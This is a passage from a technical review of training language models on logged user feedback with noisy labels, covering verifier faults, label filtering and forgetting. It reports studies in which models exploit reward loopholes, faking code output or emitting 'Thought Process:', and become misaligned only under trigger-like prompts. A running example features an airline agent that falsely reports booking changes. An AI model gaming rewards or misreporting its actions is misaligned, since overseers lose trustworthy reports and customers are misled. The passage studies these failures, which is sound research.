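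The share of wrong answers needed to cause broad misalignment varies by field. Wang and colleagues saw it starting at about 25% in health and 75% in code, although the internal feature was already active at 5%. Ouyang and colleagues found higher thresholds. Their finance models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions when 50% of the training answers were wrong, but 9.5% of their answers were harmful when 75% of the training answers were obviously wrong, and 22.5% were harmful when 90% were. Their code models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions at any share of wrong training answers.

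Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to distrust such thresholds. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it the usual questions. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts slightly resemble the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

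Logged errors also cluster by subject, so a general safety test could miss the requests where the harm appears. Later training on good data may hide the problem rather than remove it. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment on their test questions with only about 200 correct examples. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless examples and could still bring the misalignment back with prompts that resembled code.

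Some of the misalignment seen after training on wrong labels may come from training on any narrow, odd dataset. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports fine-tuning on two harmless datasets of unusual preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively counted as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% an earlier study found after training on insecure code. Most of the experiments with wrong answers also used ones that someone had asked a model to get wrong, whereas the failures in a log are mostly honest mistakes. When Wang and colleagues trained on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

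### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

In RL, a wrong label is a reward for a bad answer or no reward for a good one. Most of the research is on maths and code, where a program called a verifier checks each answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error such training can stand. If each answer earns either 1 or 0, what counts is

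$$J = P(r = 1 \mid \text{right}) - P(r = 1 \mid \text{wrong})$$

A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5. Right answers still score above the group average more often than wrong ones, so training makes them more likely. In the theory, any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only slows the model's progress toward it. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts without learning, and when $J$ is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at zero when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. The judge of the airline's agent accepts 50% of real changes and 90% of false reports, so its $J$ for booking changes is −0.4, and more training would only produce more false reports.

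Several experiments support the view that models can tolerate wrong labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they reversed the test results for whole groups of answers, the final score stayed within one point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. With only 90 validation problems and a handful of runs, the uncertainty is larger than those differences, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

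Reversing all the labels in a group is a mild kind of error because it exactly inverts the comparison between the answers. At a noise rate of $p$, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to $1-2p$ of its strength, or 60% at a rate of 20%. Reversing the labels of individual answers scrambles the comparison, and doing this to just 10% of answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 when that model had 30 billion weights and 0.704 when it had 4 billion.

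Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier work that had trained a maths model on supposedly all-wrong answer keys with little loss. They checked those keys and discarded 16.4% of them, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right. Trained on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys. Across several maths tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Five algorithms that might have handled noise better didn't close the gap.

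They also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 62% needed correcting. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

The wrong maths answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, which helps explain the harm. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned rewards easily, 149% more on average than with correct keys. It had little to gain from trying other answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Logged data has the same weakness, because an earlier version of the model wrote the answers.

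### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The worst results come from verifiers with a loophole. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

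Rewarding any answer that contained a chosen word had a different effect. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and kept doing the sums. But every answer then earned a reward, which left little to learn from, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and training reinforced that habit along with the word.

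Few answers contained the trigger at first, so the initial error rate did not indicate the outcome. Egashira and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the outcome from that rate alone. A rule that rewards conversations ending in thanks could have the same flaw if the model can learn to get users to thank it without solving their problem.

Real judge models have such loopholes too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge was easily swayed by phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cover, researchers fine-tuned six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which exploited a faulty test program. Within 100 steps of RL, two of the six models were exploiting it, and their true performance collapsed.

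### Why the results disagree

Gupta and Joshi explain much of the dispute by the kind of error involved. The studies that found imperfect verifiers good enough mostly flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes.

Repetition accounts for some of the rest. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass would probably have correct ones in the next. Zhu and Kang's keys stayed wrong through all three passes. A wrong label stored in a log also stays wrong every time it comes up, unless someone relabels the log.

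When errors are random, the amount of data matters too. If there are two possible answers and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, five examples of one kind of request have a 32% chance of containing more wrong labels than right ones. With 101 examples, the chance is about 2%. The same noise rate is therefore more likely to mislead a model on rare kinds of request than on common ones.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels, and nobody has established why. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of labels flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that none had studied RL with faulty verifiers on agent tasks. The tolerance figures may therefore depend as much on the use of Qwen models and maths tasks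 as on the noise itself.

The measured effect of wrong labels can depend on how many tries the model gets at each problem. At 40% noise, the model trained by Plesner and colleagues solved 75.6% of problems on a single try, against 81.4% for the model trained on clean labels, but it solved just as many when both had 16 tries. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, by contrast, a model trained on wrong answer keys did slightly better than the untrained model on a single try but worse when both had several.

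Old benchmarks can mislead even more. Gupta and Joshi recount that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

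## Filtering the log automatically

How many wrong labels reach the training set depends on the filter and on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a share $s$ of the logged attempts succeeded, and the filter accepts a fraction $t$ of the successes and a fraction $f$ of the failures. The error share is then

$$E = \frac{(1-s)\,f}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

When a model gets worse, the same filter can produce a training set with a larger share of wrong examples. Suppose a filter accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures. If 600 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, it accepts 420 successes and 40 failures, so 8.7% of the accepted examples are wrong. If only 200 succeeded, it accepts 140 successes and 80 failures, and 36% are wrong. The error rate can also vary within a single log. A model that succeeds at 60% of requests overall may succeed at only 20% of refunds, and then more than a third of its accepted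 refund examples are wrong.

The formula is simpler when written as odds:

$$\frac{E}{1-E} = \frac{1-s}{s} \cdot \frac{f}{t}$$

The filter multiplies the odds of failure by $f/t$, which is one seventh here. If the model succeeds only 20% of the time, $f$ would have to fall from 10% to 1.7% to bring the error share back to 8.7%. The judge for the airline's agent accepts 50% of real booking changes and 90% of false reports, so it multiplies the odds by 1.8. The training set it selects therefore contains 55% false reports, compared with 40% in the unfiltered log.

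For SFT the ratio $f/t$ matters, but the $J$ that Rad and colleagues derived for RL is the difference $t - f$. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, a strict filter with $t$ at 10% and $f$ at 0.5% gives an error share of only 3.2%, but its $J$ is below 0.1, so RL would learn slowly from it. A lenient filter with $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 30% has a $J$ of 0.65 but an error share of 17%. An operator therefore can't choose a good threshold without knowing whether SFT or RL will follow.

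### Trusting the examples with a small loss

Small-loss selection uses the network being trained to filter its own training data. Networks fit shared patterns before individual errors, so early in training a wrong label tends to have a higher loss than a right one. The program trains the network briefly, ranks the examples by loss and keeps those with the lowest loss. An estimate of the share of wrong labels sets the cutoff. If the estimate is 8.7%, the program drops the 40 examples with the highest loss out of 460.

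A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks together to reduce this risk. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The two networks start from different random weights, so they should make somewhat different errors, and each can filter out some wrong labels that the other would learn. This fails when both networks easily learn the same wrong label.

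Applying either method directly to logged answers is awkward because an earlier version of the model wrote them. An answer's loss mostly shows how typical it is of that model. If the airline's agent makes the booking change 60% of the time and falsely claims to have made it 40% of the time, the losses of the two responses are about 0.5 and 0.9, a small gap to filter on. It makes more sense to apply these methods to the grades. The operator trains a classifier to predict whether an entry was marked a success, then looks for marks to which the classifier assigns a low probability.

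In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested co-teaching on labels of this kind. They had Llama 3 70B label four collections of text, trained BERT classifiers on its labels and scored the classifiers against the true labels. Across seven sets of labels, co-teaching changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.7 points. On SemEval, where the task is to name the relationship between two nouns in a sentence, about half of Llama's labels were wrong, and co-teaching raised accuracy by less than a point. When the researchers flipped half of the SemEval labels at random, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points. The gain was also larger on GPT-4o's labels, at 4.2 points.

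When language models label text, their mistakes depend on its meaning. Ye and colleagues found that Llama confused related categories, got some categories wrong far more often than others, and shared much of this pattern with other language models. A classifier can learn such errors as easily as it learns the right labels, so the mislabelled examples also have a small loss. Ye and colleagues' method, SiDyP, compares each text with similar texts whose labels look reliable, keeps several candidate labels and narrows them down during training. It raised accuracy on SemEval from about 51% to 64%. The comparison helps only if most of the similar texts have the right label, and few would if the judge mislabelled a whole kind of request.

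### Estimating how the labels go wrong

Confident learning, developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, estimates which labels get confused with which others. For a log graded as successes and failures, it works as follows.

1. The program splits the graded log into, say, five parts. It trains a classifier on four of them and predicts the grades in the fifth, and repeats this until every entry has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it.
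2. For each grade, it averages the probability that the classifier gave to that grade over all the entries that carry it. The average becomes the threshold for that grade, for example 0.85 for success and 0.6 for failure.
3. An entry counts as an apparent success if its predicted probability of success reaches 0.85, and as an apparent failure if its predicted probability of failure reaches 0.6. Entries that reach neither threshold stay out of the count.
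4. The program tabulates the given grades against the apparent ones. Entries marked as successes that appear to be failures, and the reverse, are suspected errors. It removes them and trains on the rest.

In the first example, the count might divide the 460 accepted entries into 400 apparent successes, 35 apparent failures and 25 entries that reach neither threshold. The estimated error share would then be about 8%, close to the true 8.7%. Separate thresholds matter because a classifier often gives lower confidence scores to one class than to another, and a single threshold would then miss errors in the lower-scoring class.

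The method assumes that errors depend on an entry's class and not on its content. If the judge marks every false booking report as a success, each of the five classifiers learns to label such reports as successes, and none of them flags the error. The method also needs predictions from a classifier that hasn't trained on the entry. Using the latest checkpoint in a continual loop would save money, but that checkpoint has already trained on the replayed examples and may have memorised their wrong labels.

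Loss correction keeps all the examples and changes the loss instead. It starts from a noise matrix, which lists the probability $P(\tilde z \mid z)$ of each observed label $\tilde z$ for each true label $z$. The filter in the first example has the matrix

| | Marked a success | Marked a failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Really a success | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Really a failure | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The classifier predicts the true label, and the program passes that prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the observed one:

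$$L = -\log \sum_z P(\tilde z \mid z)\, p_\theta(z \mid x, y)$$

If the classifier gives an entry a 60% chance of being a success, the corrected prediction is a $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 46\%$ chance that the filter marks it a success. Ordinary training would pull the classifier's estimate down to 46%, but with the correction the estimate can stay at 60% and still fit the labels.

An operator can use the same matrix to calculate the success rate from the acceptance rate $a$, as $s = (a-f)/(t-f)$. An acceptance rate of 46% gives $(0.46-0.1)/(0.7-0.1) = 60\%$. This result is accurate only if the matrix is. If $f$ has risen to 20% since the operator last measured it, the real success rate is 52%. If the filter accepts failures as often as successes, the formula divides by zero.

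Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, bring this idea to language models and learn the reliability of each annotator during fine-tuning. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\tilde y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

The training program adjusts the reliability $\beta_i$ of annotator $i$ together with the model's weights. This requires a record of who gave each label, but no labels known to be correct. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the observed label a probability of 2%. The example's gradient is then scaled to 0.9% of its normal size if the annotator's reliability is 0.1, and to 42% if it is 0.9.

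Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on labels from a mix of the most and least reliable crowdworkers. With one label per comment, the 250-million-weight version's accuracy at spotting personal attacks on Wikipedia rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. Across three such datasets, their method beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons. In some of these tests, majority voting did worse than training on all the labels unfiltered, because unreliable workers could outvote reliable ones. The method made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, where the labels came from trained raters who were about equally reliable.

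An operator could treat each source of labels in a log (thumbs, follow-up messages, a judge model) as an annotator. The method gives each source a single reliability estimate for all requests unless the operator splits the log into tasks, so a judge that is good at refunds and bad at bookings would get an average. The estimates were also poor when there were only two options. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the method put the reliability of an annotator who was right 90% of the time at between 0.28 and 0.44. It still ranked the annotators correctly and improved the model, but its estimates for a log graded as successes and failures would not be usable as accuracies. The largest model tested had 780 million weights, and the method needs a fixed list of labels, so the results are little evidence of how it would work on open-ended answers.

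### Judges that can abstain

A large language model can judge a logged attempt directly and output its confidence that the attempt is good. The filter accepts entries above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one, both set by the operator. It abstains on the rest, which are left out of training or sent for a closer check. In SFT, rejection and abstention have the same effect, since the model isn't trained on the entry either way. In RL and in methods like DPO, training makes a rejected answer less likely, so abstaining protects good answers that fall between the thresholds.

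Abstention also discards good examples. In the example with 200 successes and 800 failures, suppose a higher threshold lets through only 80 successes and 16 failures. The error share falls from 36% to 17%, but the filter loses 60 good examples that the old threshold accepted. These are probably not a random sample, because judges tend to have the lowest confidence on hard or unusual requests.

The threshold works only if the judge's confidence is accurate, and a change in the model can make it inaccurate. Suppose that 90% of the entries rated 0.9 were successes when the model succeeded 60% of the time. If the model's success rate falls to 20% and the judge rates entries as before, then by Bayes' rule only 60% of the entries rated 0.9 will be successes. The operator would have to raise the threshold at a time when the log contains fewer good examples.

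*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* describes UNO, a system with a kind of abstention built in. The model turns the feedback in each conversation into rules, such as "Use accessible, non-technical news style". UNO discards conversations that yield no rules and rewrites the answers in the rest to follow the rules. It then groups similar conversations and has the model predict the rules without seeing the feedback. The cognitive gap is the distance between the predicted and actual rules, on a scale from 0 to 1.

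If a group's average gap is 0.45 or less, the system trains a separate LoRA adapter on it. A judge compares the adapter's answers with the original model's, and the system keeps the adapter only if its answers win more than 53% of the time. For groups with a larger gap, the system trains a critic to suggest revisions and doesn't change the answering model's weights. A simpler version, UNO-Single, has no critic and uses the original model unchanged for these groups.

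The table shows results for Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Short request, long answer | Short request, short answer | Long request, long answer | Long request, short answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.7 | 72.2 | 57.1 | 46.5 |
| SFT on the filtered log | 67.0 | 70.4 | 55.6 | 39.0 |
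| DPO on the filtered log | 67.2 | 71.9 | 52.5 | 32.6 |
| UNO-Single | 69.6 | 72.9 | 57.1 | 47.2 |
| UNO | 70.7 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 |

In the SFT and DPO rows, ordinary training did more harm than good on most tasks, even though a language model had already filtered the data and rewritten the answers. With Qwen3-8B, SFT helped on two tasks and hurt on two.

It is less clear how much of UNO's advantage comes from the abstention. Without the grouping step, Qwen3-8B's score on short requests with long answers fell from 77.1 to 71.0, below the untrained model's 74.4. Training separate additions for separate kinds of request therefore accounts for much of the gain. Most of the logs also came from simulated users, but UNO still beat the alternatives when all of them learned from 1,200 real conversations and were tested on requests from other conversations in the same collection.

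### Checking real outcomes

Verifying outcomes can bring $f$ close to zero. The airline can compare its database before and after a conversation and reject every reported change that isn't there. But an agent can change the booking correctly and give wrong advice about baggage in the same conversation, and because the check covers only the booking, training will reinforce both. Accepting only verified entries also limits the training data to bookings and excludes conversations where a customer wanted an explanation.

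Verification can also measure how well another filter works. The operator draws entries at random, finds out what really happened, and compares this with the filter's decisions to estimate $t$ and $f$. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the filter accepted 10 of 100 verified failures, the true $f$ could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 17%. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, that corresponds to an error share of 24% to 50%. The sample must be random, because results for the entries that are easiest to check may not hold for the rest. The operator also has to repeat the measurement as the model changes.

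### New knowledge looks like noise

In a continual loop, the most valuable examples are often the ones the model would get wrong. Suppose the airline starts paying some refunds as vouchers. The old model gives the correct new answer a probability of 2% (a loss of 3.9) and the outdated answer a probability of 90% (a loss of 0.1), so a small-loss filter keeps the outdated answer and discards the correct one. *REALM*'s method has a milder form of this problem. In the earlier example, even a label from a reliable annotator lost more than half of its influence because the model gave it a low probability.

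*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* calls this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that is far from the model's predictions may contain knowledge the model lacks, or it may be nonsense, and the model's own judgement isn't enough to distinguish the two. The paper argues theoretically that a small gap between the feedback and the predictions makes noise unlikely, while a large gap barely changes the probability of noise. This assumes that noise is random and therefore rarely agrees with the model. But Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys agreed closely with their model because they were the model's own mistakes. A false report written by the airline's agent would also show a small gap, and so would seem safe.

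Researchers who train image classifiers on a stream of noisy data have faced this conflict for longer. Their models usually learn a few image categories at a time and replay a small store of old examples. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that wrong labels in the store speed up forgetting. They trained networks on handwritten digits and small photos, and accuracy on the first task fell much faster as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 60%.

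Their system, SPR, temporarily stores incoming examples and trains a network on the pictures without their labels. Among the pictures with each label, it links those that the network represents similarly, then adds the ones with the strongest links to the rest of the group to the replay store. This assumes that the correctly labelled pictures form the largest cluster. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, SPR kept out 75.5% of the wrong labels when 20% were wrong, and 54.3% when 60% were wrong. A method based on how examples behave during training kept out 36% and 12%, because it had too few examples at a time.

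The filter lowered accuracy on WebVision, a collection of web photos with real labelling errors. SPR reached 40.0%, while the same system without the filter reached 48.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that categories such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" are too abstract and varied to form a clear cluster. Unusual but correctly labelled pictures lie at the edge of any cluster, so a filter that keeps those near the centre will discard them. Kim and colleagues end by calling for a store that is diverse as well as clean.

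Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, tried to balance the two with a system called PuriDivER. When a new example arrives, the program scores every candidate for the store and drops the one with the highest score:

$$S = (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{loss} + \alpha \cdot \text{similarity to stored examples with the same label}$$

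A high loss suggests a wrong label, and a high similarity means the example adds little. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 57.4% at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 60.5% at 0.5, but it fell to 29.5% at 0.6, when diversity outweighed cleanliness. With 60% wrong labels, the best setting tested was 0.3, so noisier data calls for giving less weight to unusual examples.

PuriDivER also avoids throwing away doubtful examples. It trains normally on examples that look clean. Where the model confidently predicts a different label, PuriDivER shifts the given label towards that prediction, and it uses the remaining images without their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels wrong, it reached 52.4% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. On food photos with real labelling errors, the lead was only 13.4% to 12.0%. Relabelling would be risky on a log, since it replaces feedback with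 what the model already predicts.

Another problem appears when training goes over the same data several times. A network that has already learned a lot adapts quickly to new examples, including mislabelled ones, so the difference in loss between right and wrong labels shrinks. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, restore this difference by deliberately letting the network forget. In alternate passes over the data, the program trains only on new examples, without replaying stored ones. The loss on mislabelled stored examples then rises sharply, while the loss on correctly labelled ones stays low. The program uses this difference to update the store, then returns to the weights it saved before the pass.

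Their selection rule admits only the quarter of each new batch with the lowest loss to the store, to keep wrong labels out. Among examples from earlier tasks, it gives priority to those with a high loss, on the assumption that most wrong labels never got in and that the remaining high-loss examples are hard but correctly labeled. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, at three shares of wrong labels.

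| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain replay | 25.1 | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| Replay with co-teaching | 25.8 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| PuriDivER, adapted to several passes | 41.3 | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| Alternating replay | 44.3 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| Alternating replay with a final clean-up | 46.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 |

Co-teaching, which was designed for large fixed datasets, barely helped. The drawback of alternating replay is that half of the training passes don't affect the final model.

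These experiments avoid an important difficulty of filtering a real log. When a new category of picture arrives, all its examples are new to the network, so their losses can be compared fairly. In a log, a handful of voucher refunds would sit among thousands of familiar requests. They would have the highest losses in the batch, and a rule that admits only the lowest quarter would exclude them all. An operator could reduce the problem by ranking each kind of request separately, but a person or program would first have to identify voucher refunds as a separate kind.

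More recent work moves away from a single cut-off. *ChronoSelect* (2025) tracks each example's loss over time, sorts the examples into clean, doubtful and wrong, and trains differently on each group, although it does not deal with continual learning. *ErrorEraser* (2025) deals with continual learning and assumes that some wrong labels will always get through. It uses the distribution of the data to find suspect labels, then alters the model to remove what the model learned from them.

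### What the model forgets first

Forgetting can help to identify wrong labels, but counting how often a network forgets an example is a bad way to find them. Toneva and colleagues (2019) counted how often a network got a training example right and then wrong again, and used the count to find hard examples. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, scored tests for wrong labels by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The count scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 on handwritten digits. They attribute the low scores to networks often learning wrong labels very late, which leaves little time to forget them.

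Maini and colleagues split the data in half. They trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, wrong labels included, then trained it on the second half and recorded when it forgot each first-half example. This measure scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The second half contains many ordinary pictures that resemble the mislabelled ones but have the right label, and training on them quickly overwrites the error. Few pictures in the second half resemble a rare one, so little of that training counteracts what the network learned about it, and the network forgets it slowly.

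The measure is therefore less likely than small-loss selection to discard rare examples. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that the network had learned last, the retrained network did worse than after removing the same number at random, because many of the late-learned examples were rare and useful. With noisy labels, removing the examples the network forgot first improved accuracy. The method also works on text. When BERT learned to classify film reviews, the ten sentences it forgot earliest all had the wrong label. One of them, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", was marked as negative.

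A continual loop could collect this measure with little extra work, because each round already trains on a second set of data. The operator would test the model on old examples before and after the round, leaving out those that were replayed. Nobody in these studies tried this on a deployed language model, and it may not work well there. The model must first have learned the wrong label, which a single pass at a low learning rate may not achieve. Maini and colleagues warn that the results depend on the learning rate, since the model forgets nothing if the rate is too low and everything if it is too high. The next log must also contain the right answer to similar requests. If it repeats the same systematic error, the model will remember the error and may forget the correct examples instead.

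### Shared mistakes and missing information

Adding a second judge and keeping only the examples both accept can filter out more failures, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Consider again the 200 successes and 800 failures, with two judges that each accept 70% of successes and 10% of failures. If their decisions are independent, both accept 98 successes and 8 failures, and the error share drops from 36% with one judge to 7.5%. If the second judge instead accepts the same 80 failures as the first, while their decisions on successes remain independent, it removes 42 successes and no failures. The pair then accepts 98 successes and 80 failures, and the error share rises to 45%.

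Real judges fall somewhere in between. Ye and colleagues found that different language models confuse the same categories, which suggests that a judge from another company is less independent than one might hope. The problem is worst when the judge is the model in training, as in UNO, because it is likely to accept its own mistakes. UNO addresses this by giving the judge rules drawn from user feedback, so that some of the evidence comes from outside the model. Kongsilp went further and tested a frozen model that reads users' reactions over simulated weeks. Either approach helps only if the users noticed the mistake.

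When they didn't, there is a hard limit. Let $p_1(u)$ be the probability of a reaction $u$ after a success and $p_0(u)$ its probability after a failure. A filter that decides by reactions accepts each of them with some fixed probability, so its $t$ is a weighted sum of the $p_1(u)$ and its $f$ is the same weighted sum of the $p_0(u)$. It follows that

$$\frac{f}{t} \ge \min_u \frac{p_0(u)}{p_1(u)}$$

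No such filter can do better than accepting only conversations with the reaction that most strongly indicates a true report. Suppose customers thank the airline's agent after 80% of real booking changes and 60% of false reports. The best possible ratio of the acceptance rate for false reports to the rate for real changes is then $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. With 60 real changes and 40 false reports, accepting only the conversations that end in thanks leaves 48 real changes and 24 false reports, which cuts the error share from 40% to 33%. If customers react the same way to both, the ratio is 1 and the error share stays at 40%, whichever judge model or prompt the filter uses.

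A judge also reads the answer and can check it against its own knowledge, which matters a great deal for some requests. A strong model can solve a logged maths problem again and reject a wrong solution even if the user was delighted with it. But it can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular customer's booking changed last Tuesday. If a true report and a false one read the same and draw the same reactions, nothing in the log distinguishes them.

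The remedy is to record more in the log. If it includes the agent's calls to the booking system, even a small model could reject a reported change that has no matching call. Some failures only become apparent later, for instance when the customer arrives at the airport without a ticket. The operator can hold such conversations back until the outcome is known, but by then several rounds may have passed, and the answers will come from a much older version of the model.

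## Why training on new data erases old abilities

Training can make a model forget even when every label is correct. Many abilities depend on the same weights, and a training step changes those weights to fit the new examples, even if that makes the model worse at other tasks.

### What one step does to an old answer

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on something the model can already do, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the old and new losses. A step on the new data moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by about

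$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

The slope term, $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$, is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the step improves the old ability along with the new one, and positive when they oppose each other, so the old loss rises. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls the improvement synergy and the harm interference.

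The curvature term contains $H_{\text{old}}$, which measures how fast the slope of the old loss changes as the weights move. This term matters most for abilities the model has learned well, because their loss is near a minimum, where the slope is almost zero and moving the weights either way raises the loss.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. With weights $(1, 0)$, it correctly outputs 1 for the old input $(1, 0)$, but it also outputs 1 for a new input, $(1, 1)$, where the correct output is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on the new example is the error times the input, or $(1, 1)$. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to $(0.5, -0.5)$. This corrects the output for the new input but lowers the output for the old one from 1 to 0.5.

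The weights $(1, -1)$ would have given both right answers, so the model could fit both examples. But nothing in the new example indicated that the old answer depended on the first weight alone, so the step changed both weights equally. Alternating training between the two examples would lead to $(1, -1)$.

In this example, the slope term is zero because the old answer was exactly right before the step, so the entire 0.125 rise in the old loss comes from curvature. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the slope and curvature terms in small networks that learned to tell one pair of image classes apart and then another. After twenty steps of training on the second pair, the slope term made up 10% to 35% of the estimated rise in the old loss when the network had learned the first pair well, and 23% to 57% when it had only half learned it.

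In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) found that 17 of 19 single updates that sharply raised a small language model's loss on an old task did so mainly through the slope term. This seems to contradict Kwapong's result, but the two are compatible because Kwapong measured the total movement away from a well-learned starting point, while Ruscio and colleagues measured individual updates along the way. After the first step in the two-weight example, the old answer is wrong and its gradient is no longer zero, so later steps can also do damage through the slope.

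The example also shows which old answers are at risk. The old answer changes by

$$-\eta \times \text{(new error)} \times (x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}) = -0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = -0.5$$

If the new input had been $(0, 1)$, the dot product of the inputs would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed at 1. In a large network, the relevant dot product is between the gradients of the two outputs. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses this to predict forgetting before the new training starts, since the calculation needs only the old weights, the new examples and a sample of old inputs. Forgetting is most likely when the network processes an old request much like the new ones but the old request needs a different answer. For example, an airline's agent that learns to offer vouchers for cancelled flights might start offering them for lost luggage too.

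Over a whole round of training, forgetting depends on the size of the weight change as well as its direction. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), forgetting from small changes depends on the squared distance the weights have moved and the curvature of the loss along that path. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model with enough capacity can learn without forgetting, provided its behaviour on the old data doesn't drift.

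### Surprising labels push harder

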